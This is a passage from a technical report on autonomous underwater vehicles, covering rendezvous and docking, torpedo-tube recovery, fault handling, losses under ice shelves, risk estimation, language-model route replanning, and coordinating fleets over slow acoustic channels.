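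A vehicle often has to meet something at the end of its mission, or midway to recharge. On the surface, satellite fixes make this easy. A vehicle that meets a submarine, or must stay hidden, has to reach the meeting point using its own estimate of its position, then get close enough for the two to detect each other by sound.

If the position error follows a bell curve with root-mean-square size s, and the two sides can hail each other up to a range R, the chance that the vehicle arrives within hailing range is 1 − exp(−R²/s²). The table uses drift rates from the earlier sections and hailing ranges of 5.5 km for a good link and 1 km for a poor one.

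| Time since the last fix | Position error | Chance of meeting, 1 km range | Chance of meeting, 5.5 km range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One day, 0.5% drift | 0.9 km | 71% | over 99% |
| Ten days, 0.1% drift | 1.8 km | 27% | over 99% |
| Ten days, 0.5% drift | 8.9 km | 1% | 32% |

A poor acoustic link does nearly as much harm here as poor navigation. Most packets failed at 1 km at La Spezia, so the 1 km column is not an especially pessimistic case, though a hail can be repeated many times and only has to get through once.

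A host ship can make up for some of the vehicle's position error by searching. In the worst case in the table, the vehicle is 95 per cent likely to be within 15.4 km of the agreed point. A ship searching at 10 knots could cover that circle in under four hours with a hailing range of 5.5 km, or in about 20 hours with a range of 1 km. The ship's own noise would probably shorten the range, so it would have to slow down or stop to listen.

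A vehicle can also miss the rendezvous by arriving late. The one-knot current in the ten-day example stretched a 60-hour leg to 80 hours, so a host that waited six hours past the agreed time would leave 14 hours too soon. The vehicle could keep to the schedule by running at 5 knots through the water, but that would use almost twice the planned battery for the leg. Planning to arrive early uses less energy, because the vehicle can then circle slowly until the host comes, or rest on the seabed if the water is shallow enough. The plan should also name a second place and time, because after a missed meeting neither side can tell the other what it will do next.

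### Docking stations

A seabed docking station can recharge an underwater vehicle, copy its data and load new orders without a trip to the surface. Some stations can move. Marine Technology Magazine shows one, the Liberty, which the offshore company Oceaneering pairs with its Freedom vehicle.

Docking demands far more precision than a rendezvous. The vehicle may start with a position error of perhaps a kilometre and has to enter an opening a metre or two wide. It uses a series of sensors, each of which has to bring it within range of the next. Dead reckoning brings it within acoustic range of the dock, and an array of acoustic receivers then gives the dock's direction and distance. A given error in direction matters less as the vehicle gets closer: an error of one degree causes a miss of 8.7 metres from 500 metres away, but only half a metre from 30 metres. Over the last stretch, a camera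 that looks for lights on the dock can take over if the water is clear.

A docking station is also fixed in place, and someone has to install it, power it and, in wartime, protect it. Furgolle notes that the military ecosystem for fully integrating underwater vehicles does not yet exist, and docks would be a large part of it.

### Recovery through a torpedo tube

A submarine is the most useful dock for a navy. The US Navy began launching and recovering Razorback vehicles from submarines in 2015, using a dry deck shelter, a chamber on the deck that divers operate. Few submarines can carry the shelter, but all of them have torpedo tubes. The REMUS 600 is 324 mm across and a standard tube is 533 mm, which leaves about 10 cm on each side, minus the thickness of the protective capsule that lines the tube. The capsule is meant to contain a fire or shock, because the crew would live alongside the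 vehicle's batteries.

The Navy ran its first complete test of a tube-launched REMUS 600, called Yellow Moray, from USS Delaware in December 2023. During trials in American waters, operators had trouble getting the vehicle back, so the Navy rewrote its procedures and redesigned the controls.

In the next attempt, in a Norwegian fjord in February 2025, the vehicle failed to return to the tube after multiple tries, according to the Navy's own account, *USS Delaware Completes First Yellow Moray UUV Operations* (Cole, 2025). A support ship picked it up, and technicians found damage to a critical part. Naval News' *US Navy Submarine Force Steps Up UUV Activities* reports that Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, then the commander of US submarine forces, described two outings. The crew recovered the vehicle after several tries on the first but could not recover it on the second.

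The Navy shipped the vehicle to the United States, replaced the part and sent it back to Norway. A crane could not load it, so divers put it in through a torpedo tube at the pier. Delaware then launched and recovered it three times without divers, on trips of six to ten hours each.

Three successes are encouraging but prove little about reliability. If every recovery had a 50% chance of failing, three successes in a row would still happen one time in eight. The location also matters, because a test range has support ships nearby and nobody hunting the submarine. Gaucher said the three trips took place on a British test range off the north-west of the United Kingdom, but Submarine Force, U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Pacific Submarine Force Commander visits USS Theodore Roosevelt as RIMPAC 26 Concludes* (2026) places them near Norway and calls them tactical.

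The newer REMUS 620 is at an earlier stage. In October 2025 it swam into a full-scale copy of a submarine's torpedo tube at Seneca Lake, New York, and backed out again. Carl Hartsfield of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution called entering the tube "the hardest part of the cycle" (Naval News, *US Navy continues AUV*, 2025). The vehicle enters nose first because it has the most control when moving forward, and leaves tail first so that the crew don't have to take it apart and turn it round in the torpedo room after each trip. The copy was fixed in place, whereas a real submarine moves and disturbs the water around its hull.

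L3Harris sells a rival system for its Iver4 vehicle. In *Engagement Superiority* (2025), the company says it launched and recovered the vehicle from a submarine with the Royal Navy in the Mediterranean. In March 2026 it announced a Pentagon contract to supply the system to the US Navy (L3Harris, 2026). A company executive told Burgess, in *L3Harris Develops Torpedo Tube Launch and Recovery System for AUVs*, that the vehicle returns to the tube by itself after a single command. He said the submarine has to stay within certain limits during the return, but would not say what they are.

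Those limits, presumably on speed, depth and manoeuvring, matter a good deal to a captain. During recovery the submarine has to hold steady near an agreed place and exchange signals with the vehicle, when an enemy may have followed it there. In August 2026 the Pacific submarine force was still citing Delaware's three recoveries as its milestone, so there has probably been no larger public success since. When the recovery in Norway failed, a surface ship was there to collect the vehicle. In hostile water the crew would need a second meeting point in the mission plan, or would have to leave the vehicle behind.

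## What the vehicle does when something fails out of contact

A submerged vehicle that is out of contact can't receive instructions when something fails, so its mission plan needs default behaviours for faults as well as for missed communications. The usual default is to surface and wait for a ship. This works well for research vehicles in open water, but it is impossible under ice and may be the worst choice near an enemy.

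### Detecting the fault

Faults that are easy to detect each have a sensor. *Casualty Monitoring System for Autonomous Vehicle* (Licis, Lockwood and colleagues, 2015), a US Navy patent, describes a system that detects leaks when seawater short-circuits electrical contacts at the bottom of the hull. The system also measures depth, battery voltage and temperature, and the pressure inside the hull. Gliders record why they aborted a mission. Three Rutgers logs give the causes as a leak in the forward compartment (2022), excessive depth (2022) and running past a time limit (2026).

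A vehicle can also go wrong while every sensor reads normal. In 1999, seven hours after launch, a software bug left the British vehicle Autosub1 circling in the North Sea at its correct depth, in an oval 125 metres by 75. *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007) reports that people on the research ship easily found it by listening for its acoustic pinger. With no ship nearby, the software needs a rule for detecting that the vehicle has stopped making progress. In the ten-day example, each survey line takes about 1.8 hours, so it would be reasonable to trigger an alarm after three hours without reaching a new waypoint.

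### Choosing a response

The mildest response is to continue the mission with reduced capability. The seabed-mining company Impossible Metals expects its robot to finish a mission with a broken arm, but a leak alarm ends the mission and starts an emergency ascent. The other options are to return home, to surface, or to sink to the seabed and wait. Waiting on the seabed is possible only where the water is shallower than the hull's crush depth.

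Licis and colleagues divide responses to failures by urgency. If the battery overheats, the hull pressure rises too far or the vehicle goes too deep, dedicated circuits cut the main power without waiting for software, and a buoyancy device floats the vehicle up. The monitor reports leaks, high current and low voltage to the main controller, which chooses a response based on the mission. For example, the controller might tolerate a slow leak for a few hours to avoid surfacing beside a hostile patrol boat.

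The ranking also has to be consistent with the rest of the plan. The "never" lines in the ten-day plan include one on keeping clear of the seabed, so as written the vehicle would not be allowed to settle on the bottom in an emergency. Planners have to state which limits a damaged vehicle may break.

### Timers and drop weights

If the main computer has crashed or lost power, a simpler mechanism has to bring the vehicle up, usually a drop weight, which is ballast that the vehicle releases to become buoyant. Open Source Glider's *Drop weight* recommends a separate unit with its own power that monitors a regular "heartbeat" signal from the vehicle.

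The US Navy's Advanced Unmanned Search System, a vehicle for searching the seabed down to 6,100 metres, had several layers of this kind. Jones (1992), in *Advanced Unmanned Search System (AUSS) Description*, lists them:

1. The main computer dropped two 16 kg weights if it detected a leak or a low battery, or if it received no message for a set time, usually 45 minutes.
2. If the main computer failed, a second one took over the emergency functions, with a backup battery that lasted about an hour.
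3. Capacitors stored the charge that worked the releases. If that charge began to run down, the weights dropped while there was still enough.
4. If all of that failed, seawater corroded the metal links holding the weights, which gave way about 30 hours after launch.

These limits suited a vehicle that people supervised by sound. In the ten-day example, the 45-minute rule would end the mission within an hour of the first dive. The 30-hour links would release on day two, 120 nautical miles from the launch point. Links that lasted eleven days would avoid this, but a vehicle that failed on day four would lie on the seabed for a week before coming up.

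A release can also go off by mistake and strand the vehicle at the surface. The Seaglider has no drop weight, and Open Source Glider suggests that this is because its makers often work in places like the Southern Ocean, where recovering a stranded glider would cost more than replacing it. A release can also fail when it is needed. A 2018 log from MBARI, a Californian marine research institute, records a hardware fault in a long-range vehicle's drop weight. Four minutes later the software gave its first depth warning, and it ordered the weight dropped five seconds after that, when the vehicle had sunk another 12 metres. The log has no pitch reading, so it may come from a test rather than an emergency.

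A ship that is close enough can also use the patented Navy monitor to shut the vehicle down. The ship normally tracks the vehicle with one sound pulse about every eight seconds. If it sends one every two seconds instead, the monitor cuts the power and the vehicle floats up. The monitor responds only to the timing of the pulses, so an enemy who learned the interval could do the same.

### A failing thruster on day four

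Suppose the thruster motor starts to fail at hour 84 of the ten-day example, one day into the survey. Autosub3 had this kind of fault in June and July 2006, when, according to its log, the propeller lost speed on mission after mission as the motor's insulation deteriorated. The example vehicle has covered 96 of its 480 nautical miles of survey lines and has 72 per cent of its battery left. It can still make 2.5 knots, but it now uses as much battery per mile at that speed as it did at 4 knots before the fault.

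The battery is sufficient, but the trip home now takes 96 hours instead of 60, so the vehicle has to leave the survey by hour 144 to arrive on time. Its orders are to leave by hour 180, a time calculated for a healthy vehicle, and leaving then would bring it home a day and a half late. The software therefore has to recalculate the latest departure time from the speed it measures. Against a one-knot current, the trip would take 160 hours, and the vehicle would arrive four hours late even if it left immediately.

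If there is no current, the vehicle has time to spend another 42 hours finishing Area A before it heads home. Whether to do so depends partly on how likely the motor is to stop altogether. If that chance is 1 per cent an hour, a vehicle that leaves now gets home 38 per cent of the time, and one that finishes Area A first gets home 25 per cent of the time. Finishing would still bring back more survey on average (50 miles against 37) because the recordings would cover twice as much. The commander therefore has to decide before launch how many miles of sonar recordings the vehicle itself is worth.

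In friendly open water, a better option is to surface, call, and wait for a ship. At 12 knots, a ship would take 20 hours to arrive from the launch point. Elsewhere, this may not be possible.

| Surroundings | Motor still turning | Motor stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly open water | Surface, call and wait | Drop the weight, then call and wait |
| Ice overhead | Retrace the route to open water, then surface | Keep a pinger going and hope for a rescue |
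| Shipping lane overhead | Stay deep, leave the lane, then surface | Settle on the seabed if it is shallow enough |
| Hostile waters | Go home submerged | Settle on the seabed and wait for a coded signal |

Under ice, releasing the drop weight would pin the vehicle against the underside. If the survey area were 15 km in from the ice edge, getting out at 2.5 knots would take a little over three hours. At the same 1 per cent risk of failure an hour, the vehicle would have a 97 per cent chance of getting out, so it should abandon Area A and leave at once. If the motor stopped, Griffiths and Trembanis think a remotely operated vehicle might reach it within a few hundred metres of the edge of an ice shelf. Further in, someone would have to drill through the ice and would need to know the vehicle's position accurately.

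A shipping lane is a smaller problem because the vehicle needs only an hour to get clear from the middle of a lane five nautical miles wide, and it can stay well below the ships' keels as it goes. If it can't move and drifts among ships at night with its hull low in the water, it is a hazard to small craft as well as to itself.

In hostile waters, the equipment that makes a research vehicle easy to find works against it. The Advanced Unmanned Search System came up with a flashing strobe and a radio beacon that an aircraft could pick up 22 miles away, anywhere in a circle of about 1,500 square miles. A naval vehicle would have to leave such equipment switched off. Even then, an enemy may capture the broken-down vehicle, as Iran captured the Dive-LD, and with it the recordings and software. Going home submerged keeps it hidden for four days but gives the motor four days in which to stop. Waiting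 on the seabed makes sense only if someone is willing to come for it, and people ashore would know only that it had missed its check-ins and was probably somewhere in the survey square. (Some sea mines disable themselves instead.)

### Vehicles that disappeared under the ice

On 16 February 2005, Autosub2 disappeared beneath about 250 metres of ice, 15 km in from the edge of the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica. *The ice pack may shut the door in our face* (Fazackerley, 2005), a press account, reports that the robot tried to float to the surface but had 200 metres of ice above it. The official inquiry was less certain, because nobody could recover the vehicle. *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) rates an abort command and a loss of power as equally likely causes. If it was an abort, the vehicle may have been lost because of a safety response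 meant for open water.

The inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 put a 52 per cent probability on a fault from manufacture or assembly, 25 per cent on maintenance and 14 per cent on design. The record of its successor, Autosub3, makes that ranking plausible. Five months later, Autosub3 aborted to the surface after 1.5 km because of a network failure, which engineers eventually traced to badly crimped joints in its wiring. In open water, the fault only ended a short mission early. Before 2007, only two AUVs had attempted missions under ice shelves, and both were lost, one on its first such mission and Autosub2 on its second.

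In 2022 the Swedish vehicle Ran travelled more than 1,000 km in 27 days under the Dotson ice shelf, according to the University of Gothenburg's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*. Its team had run over 40 missions below ice, according to the University of Houston's EAS Newsletter. In early 2024 Ran returned to Dotson but did not appear at its programmed rendezvous. A search from the ship with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones found nothing.

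The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration thinks the AUV Ran is very likely still under the ice shelf. Expedition leader Anna Wåhlin said in the University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*, "All we know is that something unexpected happened under the ice." A replacement with "more robust decision support for emergencies" is due this winter, according to the university's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*, though the university doesn't explain what that support involves.

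In open water, a vehicle that fails may at least leave debris on the surface. When the deep-diving vehicle Nereus stopped answering, its operators repeatedly sent abort codes without effect. According to the timeline from UNOLS, the consortium that coordinates American university research ships, debris was on the surface within 13 hours, which showed that the vehicle could not come back.

### Estimating the chance of loss

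A vehicle with a 7 per cent chance of loss on every mission would still return safely from 40 in a row about one time in 18, so 40 safe returns do not rule out a risk that high. Losses are too rare to give a precise rate for any one vehicle, so British engineers used faults, which are much more common, to estimate the risk of loss.

Before Autosub3's 2009 campaign under the ice of Pine Island Glacier, Brito, Griffiths and Trembanis gave ten specialists a list of 63 faults from 28 missions. *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (2008) reports the specialists' estimates of the probability that each fault would lead to loss in open water, near a coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. The risk depends heavily on the surroundings. In a worked example for the specialists, Griffiths and Trembanis put the probability of loss from a bug that sent Autosub1 round in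 circles at 0.001 in open water, 0.003 near a coast, 0.1 under sea ice and 0.7 under an ice shelf. A naval version would also need estimates for hostile waters, with capture counted as a loss.

The engineers then took a weighted average of the specialists' estimates for each fault and built a survival curve, which gives the probability that the vehicle is still safe after a given distance. The standard Kaplan-Meier method multiplies together a factor of 1 − 1/n for each loss, where n is the number of missions that got at least that far. Brito and colleagues adapted it to count a fault as a fraction of a loss. If eight missions reached 20 km and one had a fault there that the specialists rated at 0.1, the curve is multiplied by 1 − 0.1/8, a drop of 1.25 per cent. An actual loss would lower it by 12.5 per cent.

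| Planned campaign | Estimated chance of losing Autosub3 | Monitored distance before each mission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum missions, no sea ice in front of the glacier | 10% | 28 km |
| Minimum missions, 30 km of sea ice | 17% | 33 km |
| All desired missions, no sea ice | 20% | 43 km |
| All desired missions, 30 km of sea ice | 23% | 48 km |

The vehicle's owner accepted all four figures. They depend on first running the vehicle for the monitored distance where a ship could still recover it, so that early faults appear there rather than under the ice. This doesn't catch every fault; the Autosub1 bug, for example, appeared only after 34 km.

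The estimates are weakest when the probabilities are small. A specialist who rated each of the 63 faults at 0.01 would be predicting a 47 per cent chance of loss over those missions, and Griffiths and Trembanis asked respondents to do this multiplication to check their own answers. The estimates also go out of date. Furlong and Brito (2009), in *Reliability Case Notes No. 4*, investigated a position sensor that had failed on a sister vehicle and aborted its mission. Autosub3 was about to go under the ice with the same part, and the same failure there would have caused its loss. Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, acknowledge that such assessments rest on subjective judgement as much as on statistics.

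### Replanning with a language model

In *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose a new route when something went wrong, to deal with faults that no default behaviour covers.

In LASSA, ordinary control software steers the vehicle and checks it ten times a second. If the vehicle is more than 3 metres off its track for five checks in a row, the software sends the model a description of the vehicle's state and its task. The model replies with a turning radius, a speed and a list of waypoints. A separate program, the solver, then checks that the route stays inside the permitted area, that the speed is within limits, and that the vehicle can physically make the turns. The tightest possible turn is roughly

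R = L / (2 sin δ)

where L is the vehicle's length and δ the largest effective rudder angle. If the route fails a check, the model tries again with a note of which check it failed. After a set number of failures, the vehicle holds its last heading and slows down.

The team removed the lower rudder from a 1.83-metre vehicle and commanded a 4-metre turn, although without that rudder it could turn no tighter than about 10 metres. The vehicle ran wide, as intended. The model output a new plan with a 12-metre radius and a speed of 1 knot instead of 2. The plan passed the solver's check on the first attempt, and the vehicle finished its route. In a run with all rudders working, the vehicle strayed up to 2.8 metres off track, which did not trigger the alarm because the threshold was 3 metres.

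Those two runs took place in a calm lake 1 to 2 metres deep. The vehicle stayed within 30 centimetres of the surface, where it had satellite positioning and full mobile-phone coverage, and the model ran on a computer ashore. The trial therefore demonstrated the replanning loop but not its use out of contact, and the team leaves running the model on board to future work. The 10-metre limit came from the team's earlier turning trials, so the solver already had the right figure for this fault. It would not have one for a fault nobody had foreseen. A one-line rule to slow down and turn wider might have worked as well, but the team didn't compare the two approaches.

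The other faults were only simulated. In one, the Doppler log gave false readings, and the model cut the largest sideways position error from 3.3 metres to 0.8 by making the navigation software rely less on the log and more on satellite positions. This would not help a submerged vehicle. The last-resort response of holding a heading is also doubtful outside a lake, because under an ice shelf it may take the vehicle further in.

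## Coordinating several underwater vehicles over a slow acoustic channel

A group of vehicles can work faster than one and can keep working if one breaks down. In the ten-day example, one vehicle takes five days to run 480 nautical miles of survey lines, while eight vehicles would take 15 hours. If one of the eight failed, the other seven could finish its lines, but only if their software detected the failure. All the vehicles share one slow acoustic channel, so each has to keep its transmissions short and take turns with the others.

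### Time slots

If two modems transmit in the same band at once, their signals overlap at some receivers, which may make both messages unreadable. The simplest remedy is time-division multiple access (TDMA), which gives each vehicle its own time slot for transmitting.

Suppose eight vehicles work within 5 km of one another and take turns sending 256-bit messages at 100 bit/s. Each message lasts 2.56 seconds. The sound takes up to 3.3 seconds to reach the farthest vehicle, and the next sender has to wait that long (the guard time). Each slot therefore lasts 5.9 seconds, and each vehicle can transmit about once every 47 seconds.

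At 4 knots, a vehicle covers 97 metres during each 47-second cycle. It gets an average of 5.4 bit/s, and the channel is silent for more than half of the cycle. A 1,000 bit/s modem would only shorten the cycle to 29 seconds, because the guard time stays the same. Keeping the vehicles within 1 km of one another would cut it to 26 seconds, even at 100 bit/s.

The timetable works only if the vehicles' clocks agree. An ordinary quartz clock can run fast or slow by 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day. Two clocks that drift in opposite directions at that rate are 3.5 seconds apart after a day, which is more than the guard time. The vehicles need better clocks, or software that corrects their existing clocks using the arrival times of other vehicles' messages.

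A 256-bit message has room for a surprising amount if the designers pack it tightly:

| Content | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| Sender and type of message | 8 |
| Position, in 1-metre steps from a corner of the area | 32 |
| Depth, heading and speed | 22 |
| Likely size of the position error | 6 |
| Battery level and fault code | 15 |
| Map of finished survey lines, one bit for each of 67 lines | 67 |
| One detected object: position, type, length, confidence | 42 |
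| Next task, and minutes needed to reach it | 16 |
| Code that authenticates the sender | 32 |
| Check for transmission errors | 16 |

The map of finished lines helps coordination the most. Each vehicle merges the maps it receives with its own and sends out the result, so a vehicle can learn that a line is finished even when it is out of range of the one that finished it. A lost message does no lasting harm, because the next one contains the whole map. If each vehicle reported only the line it had just finished, one lost message could cause another vehicle to repeat that line.

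The error check lets a receiver discard a damaged message but not repair it. The vehicle still has to surface or return before it can deliver images.

### Polling by a leader

In a polled group, one vehicle asks the others for their reports one at a time. *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025), by Durrant, Meyers and colleagues at Brigham Young University, describes a fleet called CoUGARs that uses this method and whose basic vehicles cost less than $3,000 each. A modified BlueROV, a small commercial underwater robot, leads two of these vehicles. It asks each follower for a 28-byte report of its position, depth and status, and if no reply arrives within four seconds, it asks the next one. A person can follow the exchange through a fixed modem and send one command, to abort the mission.

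Polling needs no shared clock and is quick when the vehicles are close together, but it becomes slow over longer distances because the sound has to travel both ways. At 3 km, the round trip alone uses up the four-second limit. A leader with seven followers, all 5 km away, would need about 66 seconds for a round at 100 bit/s, compared with 47 seconds for the timetable.

If the leader fails, all reports stop. The plan can name a successor that starts polling after, say, five minutes without a request. But if the old leader is only out of range, the group has two leaders whose requests collide, so the plan also needs a rule for which one stops polling.

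### Telling a lost vehicle from a silent one

As with missed check-ins, how long the other vehicles should wait before concluding that a silent one has a problem depends on how often messages normally get through. The table gives the number of misses in a row that a healthy vehicle would produce less than 1 per cent of the time. The lower two rates were measured off La Spezia at 265 and 1,030 metres, before the vehicles changed depth.

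| Chance that a message arrives | Missed time slots | Missed polls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 2 (under 2 minutes) | 2 (2 minutes) |
| 78% | 4 (3 minutes) | 5 (6 minutes) |
| 15% | 29 (23 minutes) | 203 (3.7 hours) |

Polling does much worse on a poor link because both the request and the reply have to arrive.

In practice, messages are lost in runs, partly because the signal depends on which way the vehicles are pointing. A vehicle on a survey line holds one heading for 1.8 hours, so it might be out of contact for the whole line and regain contact when it turns around. A cautious group would wait for at least one full line in each direction before treating a vehicle as lost.

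A long silence doesn't reveal its cause, because a vehicle with a broken modem is as quiet as one that has flooded. Human operators can misjudge the cause too. In 2004 the US Navy laid about 40 modems on the seabed for a trial of its Seaweb network, and several in one area stopped working or worked badly. *Communications Performance of an Undersea Acoustic Wide-Area Network*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis (Kriewaldt, 2006), reports that the operators suspected the seafloor of creating an acoustic dead zone. In fact, fishing trawlers had almost certainly dragged two of the modems away. The recovery ship later found one displaced modem 2.5 km from its station, marked with red and green paint.

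### Dividing the area before launch

Vehicles need no messages if their work is divided before launch. Planners could cut the ten-day survey square into eight strips, each 1.7 km wide with eight or nine lines. But a vehicle that drifts by 0.5 per cent of the distance it travels would be 2.2 km off when it arrived, more than the width of a strip. Two vehicles could survey the same strip while another went unsurveyed, and all eight would record their work as complete. A satellite fix on arrival prevents this, but by the end of its 111 km of lines the vehicle would again be about 560 metres off, so the strips should overlap or the vehicles should take another fix halfway.

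If a vehicle is lost, its strip goes unsurveyed, and nobody finds out until the vehicle misses the rendezvous. Alternatively, each vehicle can take every eighth line, so that losing one leaves narrow gaps across the whole square instead of one wide hole. This is better for mapping the seabed, but a search can still miss an object that lies in a gap.

A better precaution is to have each vehicle that finishes its strip start on its neighbour's from the far end, unless the latest map shows those lines as done. A lost message may then lead a vehicle to repeat finished work, which wastes battery power but leaves no gap in the survey. The neighbour may still be working normally with a dead modem, so the two should run at different depths. Pressure sensors are accurate enough to make a separation of 20 metres safe.

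### Auctions

Vehicles need another method for assigning work that comes up during the mission. Suppose one vehicle's sonar detects a three-metre object beside the cable, and the plan calls for a second look from a different angle. In an auction, each vehicle calculates how long it would take to get there and broadcasts that time as a bid, using the 16 bits reserved in the message for the next task. Vehicle A needs 20 minutes, B needs 12 and C needs 35. Each vehicle compares its own bid with those it has received and goes only if its own is the lowest.

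If B's bid doesn't reach A, both vehicles go, and A wastes its trip. That is usually better than no vehicle going, which can happen in an auction where a leader has to confirm the winner and the confirmation is lost.

Repeating the bids reduces duplication. If 78 per cent of messages arrive, the chance that A misses B's bid three times in a row is 1 per cent, and three cycles take under two and a half minutes. If only 15 per cent arrive, the chance is 61 per cent, and the auction is hardly better than letting every vehicle go.

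The winner can also disappear on the way, so the others must reopen the task if they receive no renewed claim for a set time. On the 15 per cent link that time would have to be at least 23 minutes, almost twice as long as B's trip, so sending a second vehicle at the start would be quicker.

Cosimo and colleagues review the Collaborative Autonomy Tasking Layer, a set of message formats for such bargaining. It standardises the messages vehicles exchange about tasks but leaves delivery to the designer, who still has to decide what happens when a message is lost.

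### Correcting position with shared ranges

Vehicles can also correct their positions by using each other as acoustic beacons and measuring the distance d between them. With a request and a reply, the vehicle that asks needs only its own clock:

d = c(T − T₀)/2

Here T is the time from sending the request to receiving the reply, T₀ is the known delay inside the other modem, and c is the speed of sound. Seaweb modems get this distance without extra messages because, before sending data, a modem already sends a short request and the other replies with the settings the first should use, as Rice (2002) explains in *Undersea Networked Acoustic Communication and Navigation for Autonomous Mine-Countermeasure Systems*.

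When vehicles transmit on a timetable, each message starts at a known time, so one transmission could give every receiver its distance from the sender. But a clock error of one millisecond changes the measured distance by 1.5 metres, and the quartz clock above would cause an error of 2.6 km after a day. Keeping the distance error under 10 metres for ten days requires a clock accurate to about 8 parts per billion.

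Measuring the distance between two vehicles corrects a position estimate only along the line between them. Suppose vehicle B's estimate could be 1 km off in any direction, and vehicle A, due north of it, has just surfaced and has a position good to 10 metres. The distance between them corrects B's estimate north to south, but it may still be 1 km off to the east or west. To correct that error, B needs another distance measured from a different bearing. Vehicles that run parallel lines side by side stay on the same bearing from each other, so they can't get that second measurement.

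Vehicles that stay submerged can't correct an error they all share by measuring the distances between them. If the errors of eight vehicles are independent, sharing these distances can at best reduce them to about 35 per cent of their original size, but it can't reduce the error from a current that pushes all eight the same way. One vehicle that surfaces for a satellite fix can correct the others. If they take turns, the group can get a fix every day while each vehicle surfaces only every eighth day.

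The software also has to track where corrections came from. If vehicle A corrects its position estimate using vehicle B's, and B then corrects its own using A's, the software counts the same information twice, and both estimates look more certain than they are.

When a vehicle stops transmitting, the others lose its corrections and their navigation errors grow at the usual rate. A vehicle with a faulty compass that keeps transmitting is worse, because it spreads its error to the others.

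Seabed modems at known positions avoid much of this. Laursen (2026), in *Comms and Control*, describes seabed nodes from the British companies ecoSUB Robotics and Sonardyne that each hold a small AUV in a launch tube. The node and vehicle lie dormant until a sound signal or another trigger wakes them. The vehicle then swims out and receives position updates from the node at up to 600 metres. The companies showed the system working at a British demonstration in June 2026. Laursen writes that a network of four nodes gives wide-area coverage, but at that range four nodes cover only 4.5 square kilometres. The ten-day survey square would need about 160 nodes.

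Ranging between vehicles that are all moving is less mature. The CoUGARs modems can measure the direction a signal comes from, and the fleet has collected these measurements in the field. However, Durrant and colleagues report promising results for cooperative positioning only from simulation.

### Sending conclusions and intentions

Sending a conclusion instead of raw data also leaves more of the channel for the other vehicles. Khalil and colleagues write the method as

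s = f(x, c, q)

where x is the raw observation, c is the context (such as the state of the water), q is what the receiver needs to find out, and s is the short message that results. For a mine search, x might be a sonar image of a million bytes, and s the 42 bits in the message above for an object's position, type, length and confidence.

In the simulation by Grimaldi and colleagues, a survey vehicle called Alpha sends the labels and positions of objects to Beta, which has a mechanical arm. If Alpha's software can't identify something, it can ask a person or use Beta to get more information. But the two vehicles exchange data by light, so the test provides little evidence on whether the method tolerates the delays and data losses of an acoustic channel.

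Sender and receiver need the same codebook. If one vehicle carries last month's list of object types, it may decode 7 as an anchor while the other uses 7 for a mine. The La Spezia software similarly replaces the names of data streams with numbers from a file that has to match on every vehicle. Extracting the meaning also takes computing power and memory, which are limited on small vehicles. Khalil and colleagues warn that a short message can reveal sensitive information, and that an attacker who alters a few bits also changes the message's meaning.

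Vehicles can reduce acoustic traffic further by sending their intentions. A message such as "lines 20 to 27, then the meeting point by 14:00" lets the others predict a vehicle's position for hours, and the vehicle needs to transmit again only if its plan changes. The others then take silence to mean that all is well, but they would also hear nothing from a vehicle that sank ten minutes after sending its plan. Designers can fix this by having each vehicle send a short message at a set interval, even when it has nothing to report. If the interval is half an hour, the others may not detect a loss for that long.

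### Moving to restore a connection

Vehicles can also move to restore lost contact. In a 2011 trial in the Trondheim Fjord in Norway, vehicles in the network did this by themselves after detecting that a link had failed, according to Cosimo and colleagues. The network included two AUVs and several fixed modems.

The plan for regaining contact has to specify which vehicle moves and where. If two vehicles that are 1 km apart each head for the other's last known position, they swap places and are still 1 km apart. They should have an agreed meeting point, or a rule that only the vehicle with the higher number moves. Crossing that kilometre at 4 knots takes about eight minutes, and the survey stops during that time. If contact doesn't return at the meeting point, the vehicle should go back to its pre-launch assignment, because otherwise one lost vehicle could draw the whole group away from its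 work.

A vehicle can change depth more easily than it can change location. In the 2025 trial off La Spezia, the lead vehicle had to get an order to a follower that might have been in a shadow zone. It rose close to the surface, then repeated the order every five seconds as it went down to the new depth, giving the follower a chance to receive it from several depths. The follower ignored the repeats after the first order it received. The operator started each change of depth after the hundredth test packet arrived or, if it did not arrive, after waiting longer than the eight and a half minutes the packets should take.

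Vehicles can physically carry data as well as relay it. A vehicle that travels 5 km at 4 knots to bring another vehicle a gigabyte of recordings delivers the data at an average of 3.3 Mbit/s, thousands of times faster than an acoustic modem could over that distance. The Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Pioneers "Seaweb" Underwater Sensor Networks* lists ferrying data among the jobs a UUV can do for a seabed network.

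### Groups tested at sea

Seaweb has the longest record. Rice's *Telesonar Signaling and Seaweb Underwater Wireless Networks* describes the first trials, which used 10 anchored modems in 1998 and 15 in 1999. Messages pass from modem to modem until they reach a buoy with a radio. In 2001 a submerged submarine joined a 14-node network and exchanged messages with a command centre ashore. Another Seaweb network, which ran for 17 days, delivered 85 per cent of its ocean-current data packets to shore with no bit errors. By about 2010 the researchers had run more than 50 sea trials.

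Most of those nodes were stationary. The clearest trial with several UUVs took place in the Gulf of Mexico in February 2003. Three gliders worked with six fixed repeaters and two buoys for eight days and logged 200 km and 300 hours, according to Rice's slides, *Seaweb as a DTN pilot application*.

The 2004 trial was larger, with modems about 3 km apart over an area of 5 by 20 nautical miles. One undersea vehicle, possibly a crewed submarine, exchanged messages with a ship. The vehicle had to start every exchange by naming the nearest modem so that the ship's reply could return by the same route. Delays could last minutes and grew with distance.

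| Message | Sent | Arrived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle to ship | 264 | 104 |
| Ship's answer to vehicle | 111 | 61 |
| Vehicle's receipt to ship | 56 | 56 |

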